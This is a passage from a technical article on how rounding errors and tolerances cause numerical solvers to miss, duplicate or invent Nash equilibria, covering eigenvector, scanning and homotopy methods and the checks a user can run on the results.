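| none | two segments |
| −10⁻¹⁰ | three: (top, right), (bottom, left), and a mixed one with *x* and *y* about 10⁻¹⁰ below 1 |

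An eigenvector solver has to distinguish these cases when it computes a rank. The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values, but rounding turns zeros into numbers such as 10⁻¹⁵, so the software treats any singular value below a cut-off as zero. At degree 5, the Macaulay matrix has rank 9 without the change and rank 12 with it, and the three extra singular values are roughly as small as the change itself. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁸, the solver treats them as zero and continues as if there were infinitely many roots. With a cut-off of 10⁻¹², it finds five finite roots.

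A second rank decision separates the finite roots from those at infinity. In the original Stag Hunt, the correct rank here is 5. A solver that found a rank of 4 would set up 4 × 4 matrices and return at most four of the five roots, and even those could be wrong. Vermeersch and De Moor warn that rank decisions need great care and plan to add tools to help users make them. By default, their toolbox adds all the rows of one degree together. This requires fewer rank decisions and is more reliable than adding rows one at a time.

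Tolerances cause similar trouble when a program checks its candidates. Suppose it accepts any pair with exploitability below 10⁻⁸. In the game with the +10⁻¹⁰ change, (top, right) has exploitability 10⁻¹⁰, because player 2 would gain that much by switching to left. The program accepts this pair and (bottom, left), so it reports three equilibria when there is only one. The two false ones are far from the true one, because in each, one player never chooses the equilibrium action.

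In the game with the −10⁻¹⁰ change, the program wrongly accepts (top, left). It may also reject the mixed equilibrium, because the probabilities of bottom and right are so small that it treats them as zero. If it does, it reports three equilibria, the right number, but one is false and one is missing. The mistake is harmless here because the false equilibrium is almost identical to the missing one.

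Tolerances can also be too strict. A solver may compute a zero probability in a pure equilibrium as −10⁻¹⁵, and a program that rejects every negative number would then discard a true equilibrium.

### Roots that merge or nearly merge

Rounding errors have a much larger effect on roots that lie close together. Suppose that the payoff for taking a hare in Stag Hunt rises from 0.67 to 1.0, whatever the partner does. If both hunters use the same probability *x*, the equation becomes *x*(*x* − 1)² = 0, with a double root at 1. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the constant term changes this to

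*x*(*x* − 1)² = ±10⁻¹⁶.

Near 1, the solutions are about 1 ± 10⁻⁸ for the plus sign and 1 ± 10⁻⁸*i* for the minus sign, where *i* is the square root of −1, so the solver loses half its digits of accuracy. With the minus sign, a filter that accepts only real roots could discard the equilibrium in which both hunt stag. If the other root were at 0.99 instead of 1, the same error would move the root at 1 by only 10⁻¹⁴.

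An error of 10⁻¹⁶ can move roots by about 5 × 10⁻⁶ when three of them meet, as the regularised equilibria of Chicken do at one weight.

Vermeersch and De Moor's toolbox can recover accuracy by grouping roots at which the random shift polynomial has nearly the same value and replacing each group with its mean. The errors of +10⁻⁸ and −10⁻⁸ then largely cancel. But this step also merges two different equilibria if they lie closer together than the grouping tolerance.

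Eigenvector methods can lose even more accuracy than the equations themselves require. Parkinson and colleagues study a system that Vanni Noferini and Alex Townsend had used to show that another family of solvers was unstable. Townsend calls it the devastating example. Each of its *n* equations has the form

*x*ᵢ² + ε(*q*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + … + *q*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ) = 0,

where ε is small and the *q*s form a matrix that preserves lengths. The system has 2ⁿ roots, and all of them approach the origin as ε shrinks.

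The condition number of a root is the factor by which a small error in the equations can grow in the root. At the origin it is 1/ε, whatever the number of unknowns n. But Parkinson and colleagues prove that, for several standard ways of building the multiplication matrix, the condition number of the corresponding eigenvalue grows at least in proportion to 1/εⁿ. With four unknowns and ε = 0.01, the root's condition number is 100 and the eigenvalue's is about 10⁸, so a solver could lose six more digits of accuracy than the root's condition number implies.

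Most systems behave far better. For random quadratic systems, the ratio of the two condition numbers rose by only about 10% with each additional unknown, whereas with ε = 0.1 it was multiplied by ten. With four unknowns, the ratio grew roughly exponentially with the number of roots placed close together, although double roots caused little trouble. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that the methods are unstable but usually accurate when there are few unknowns and the roots are well separated.

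Gemp's equations for two players with two actions each have four unknowns but dozens or hundreds of roots. A nearby root that isn't an equilibrium can make the computed equilibrium less accurate. Gemp doesn't establish how errors build up through the solver's successive eigenvalue problems.

### Roots that a scan steps over

Gemp's scanning solver finds a root only if its eigenvalue is the closest one to some trial value. Suppose the trial values include 0.50 and 0.51, with none in between, and three eigenvalues lie at 0.504, 0.505 and 0.506. The first trial leads to 0.504 and the second to 0.506, so the scan never finds 0.505. A complex root or one with negative entries can also make the scan miss an equilibrium in this way.

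The trial values are also unevenly spaced, because each is the cube root of a trial probability. If the 100 probabilities are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the first two trial values are 0 and 0.216, so the scan can find at most two of the roots in that range, where the action has a probability below about 1%.

Even when the right eigenvalue is closest, inverse iteration can be slow. At each step, the unwanted part of the vector is multiplied by the ratio of the distances to the closest and second-closest eigenvalues. With a ratio of 0.1, the unwanted part shrinks a thousandfold in three steps, but with a ratio of 0.9 this takes 66 steps, and a solver that allows fewer would reject the result.

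A solver can also find the same root twice. Neighbouring trial values often lead to the same root with slightly different rounding errors, so the solver has to compare each result with those it already has. It counts one equilibrium twice if its tolerance is too small, and discards a different equilibrium nearby if the tolerance is too large. Chicken has three equilibria, so a run that counted one twice and missed another would still report the correct number.

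### Paths that cross or jump

Homotopy continuation can lose a root when two paths come close together. Suppose we start from an equation with roots 0 and 1/2 and move to one with roots 1/2 and 1:

(1 − *t*) *c*(*c* − 1/2) + *t*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 1/2) = 0.

The left side equals (*c* − 1/2)(*c* − *t*), so one path stays at 1/2 while the other rises from 0 to 1. The paths cross at *t* = 1/2, where the software cannot determine which way each one continues, so it could follow both to the same root.

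The usual remedy is to multiply the starting equation by a random complex number. The paths then pass through complex values and, in this example, never meet. They can still come close to each other. If the software takes too large a step there, its prediction may land nearer to the other path, and Newton's method then converges to the wrong root. Two paths that end at the same simple root are a sign of such a jump, and the user can follow them again with smaller steps.

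Other paths run off to infinity. The software has to stop following them at some point, and it may stop too early on a path that would have come back. Vermeersch and De Moor note that homotopy methods can also suffer from ill-conditioning.

### What a user can check

The simplest check is to compute each pair's exploitability in the original game. This catches invalid roots and poor approximations but doesn't detect missing equilibria. As the example with the +10⁻¹⁰ change shows, a very low exploitability doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium is nearby.

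We can also count the equilibria. Nashpy's support enumeration does this and prints a warning if the number is even. An odd count doesn't prove the list is complete, because the solver may have missed two equilibria, or missed one and added a false one.

For a nondegenerate game, adding up the indices, each +1 or −1, is a stricter check. The sum must be 1, which is possible only if the count is odd. The table applies all three checks to four incorrect lists:

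| Reported equilibria | What is wrong | Exploitability below 10⁻⁸? | Odd count? | Sum of indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt: (stag, stag) | two missing | yes | yes | 1 |
| Stag Hunt: (stag, stag), (hare, hare) | one missing | yes | no | 2 |
| Two-segment game with −10⁻¹⁰: (top, left), (top, right), (bottom, left) | one false, one missing | yes | yes | 3 |
| Two-segment game, unchanged: the same three pairs | infinitely many missing | yes | yes | not defined |

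The first list passes every check because the two missing equilibria have opposite indices. In the last row, more inequalities hold with equality than there are unknowns, so we have no square matrix whose determinant would give the index.

If a solver finds the maximum number of equilibria a game can have, it has found them all. A nondegenerate game with two actions per player has at most three equilibria, so three different, verified equilibria are a complete list for Chicken, Stag Hunt or Bach–Stravinsky. Most larger games have fewer equilibria than the maximum for their size, so this argument rarely applies to them.

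Counting all the roots, including the useless ones, is another helpful check on an eigenvector solver. At 1/τ = 3, Gemp's equations for Chicken have exactly 81 roots, so a solver that returns 81 different, accurate roots has missed none. But the original game may still have equilibria that the bonus removed or moved to the boundary. The scanning solver can't use this check because it looks only for roots in a limited range.

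Running the solver again with another random shift, starting vector or set of trial values can reveal equilibria it missed by chance. With the scanning solver's 90% success rate in Chicken, two independent runs both fail only 1% of the time, and even then their combined list may be complete. But every run that uses the same trial values will miss an equilibrium that lies between two of them.

Changing the weight of the entropy bonus can reveal equilibria that the bonus removed. But getting the same count at two weights is weak evidence that the solver found them all, because in Chicken it returns only one equilibrium both when the weight is too low and when it is too high.

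Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, so a solver can determine ranks and ties with certainty and needs no tolerance. In *Normal form games with N players*, for example, the open-source mathematics system SageMath prints the mixed equilibrium of a Battle of the Sexes game as (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4). To keep exact calculations fast, von Stengel recommends integer pivoting, which stores whole numbers and one common determinant so that the program doesn't have to simplify fractions at every step.

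We can also use exact arithmetic to improve an approximate result. The regularised equilibrium of Chicken at (0.597, 0.597) suggests that both drivers mix. Solving the indifference equations for those supports then gives the exact mixed equilibrium, as in the hand calculation.

For two-player games, exact vertex enumeration comes closest to a complete answer. It also lets us check whether the game is degenerate, since in a degenerate game some corner has more labels than the player has actions. In the game with two segments, player 1 has two actions but "top" has three labels. If we also find the maximal Nash subsets, we have described every equilibrium, even when there are infinitely many.

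However, the result is only as exact as the payoffs entered. If two payoffs should both be 1/3 and someone enters one as 0.3333, the tie disappears. The program then finds every equilibrium of a slightly different game, which may have only one or three equilibria even if the intended game has infinitely many.
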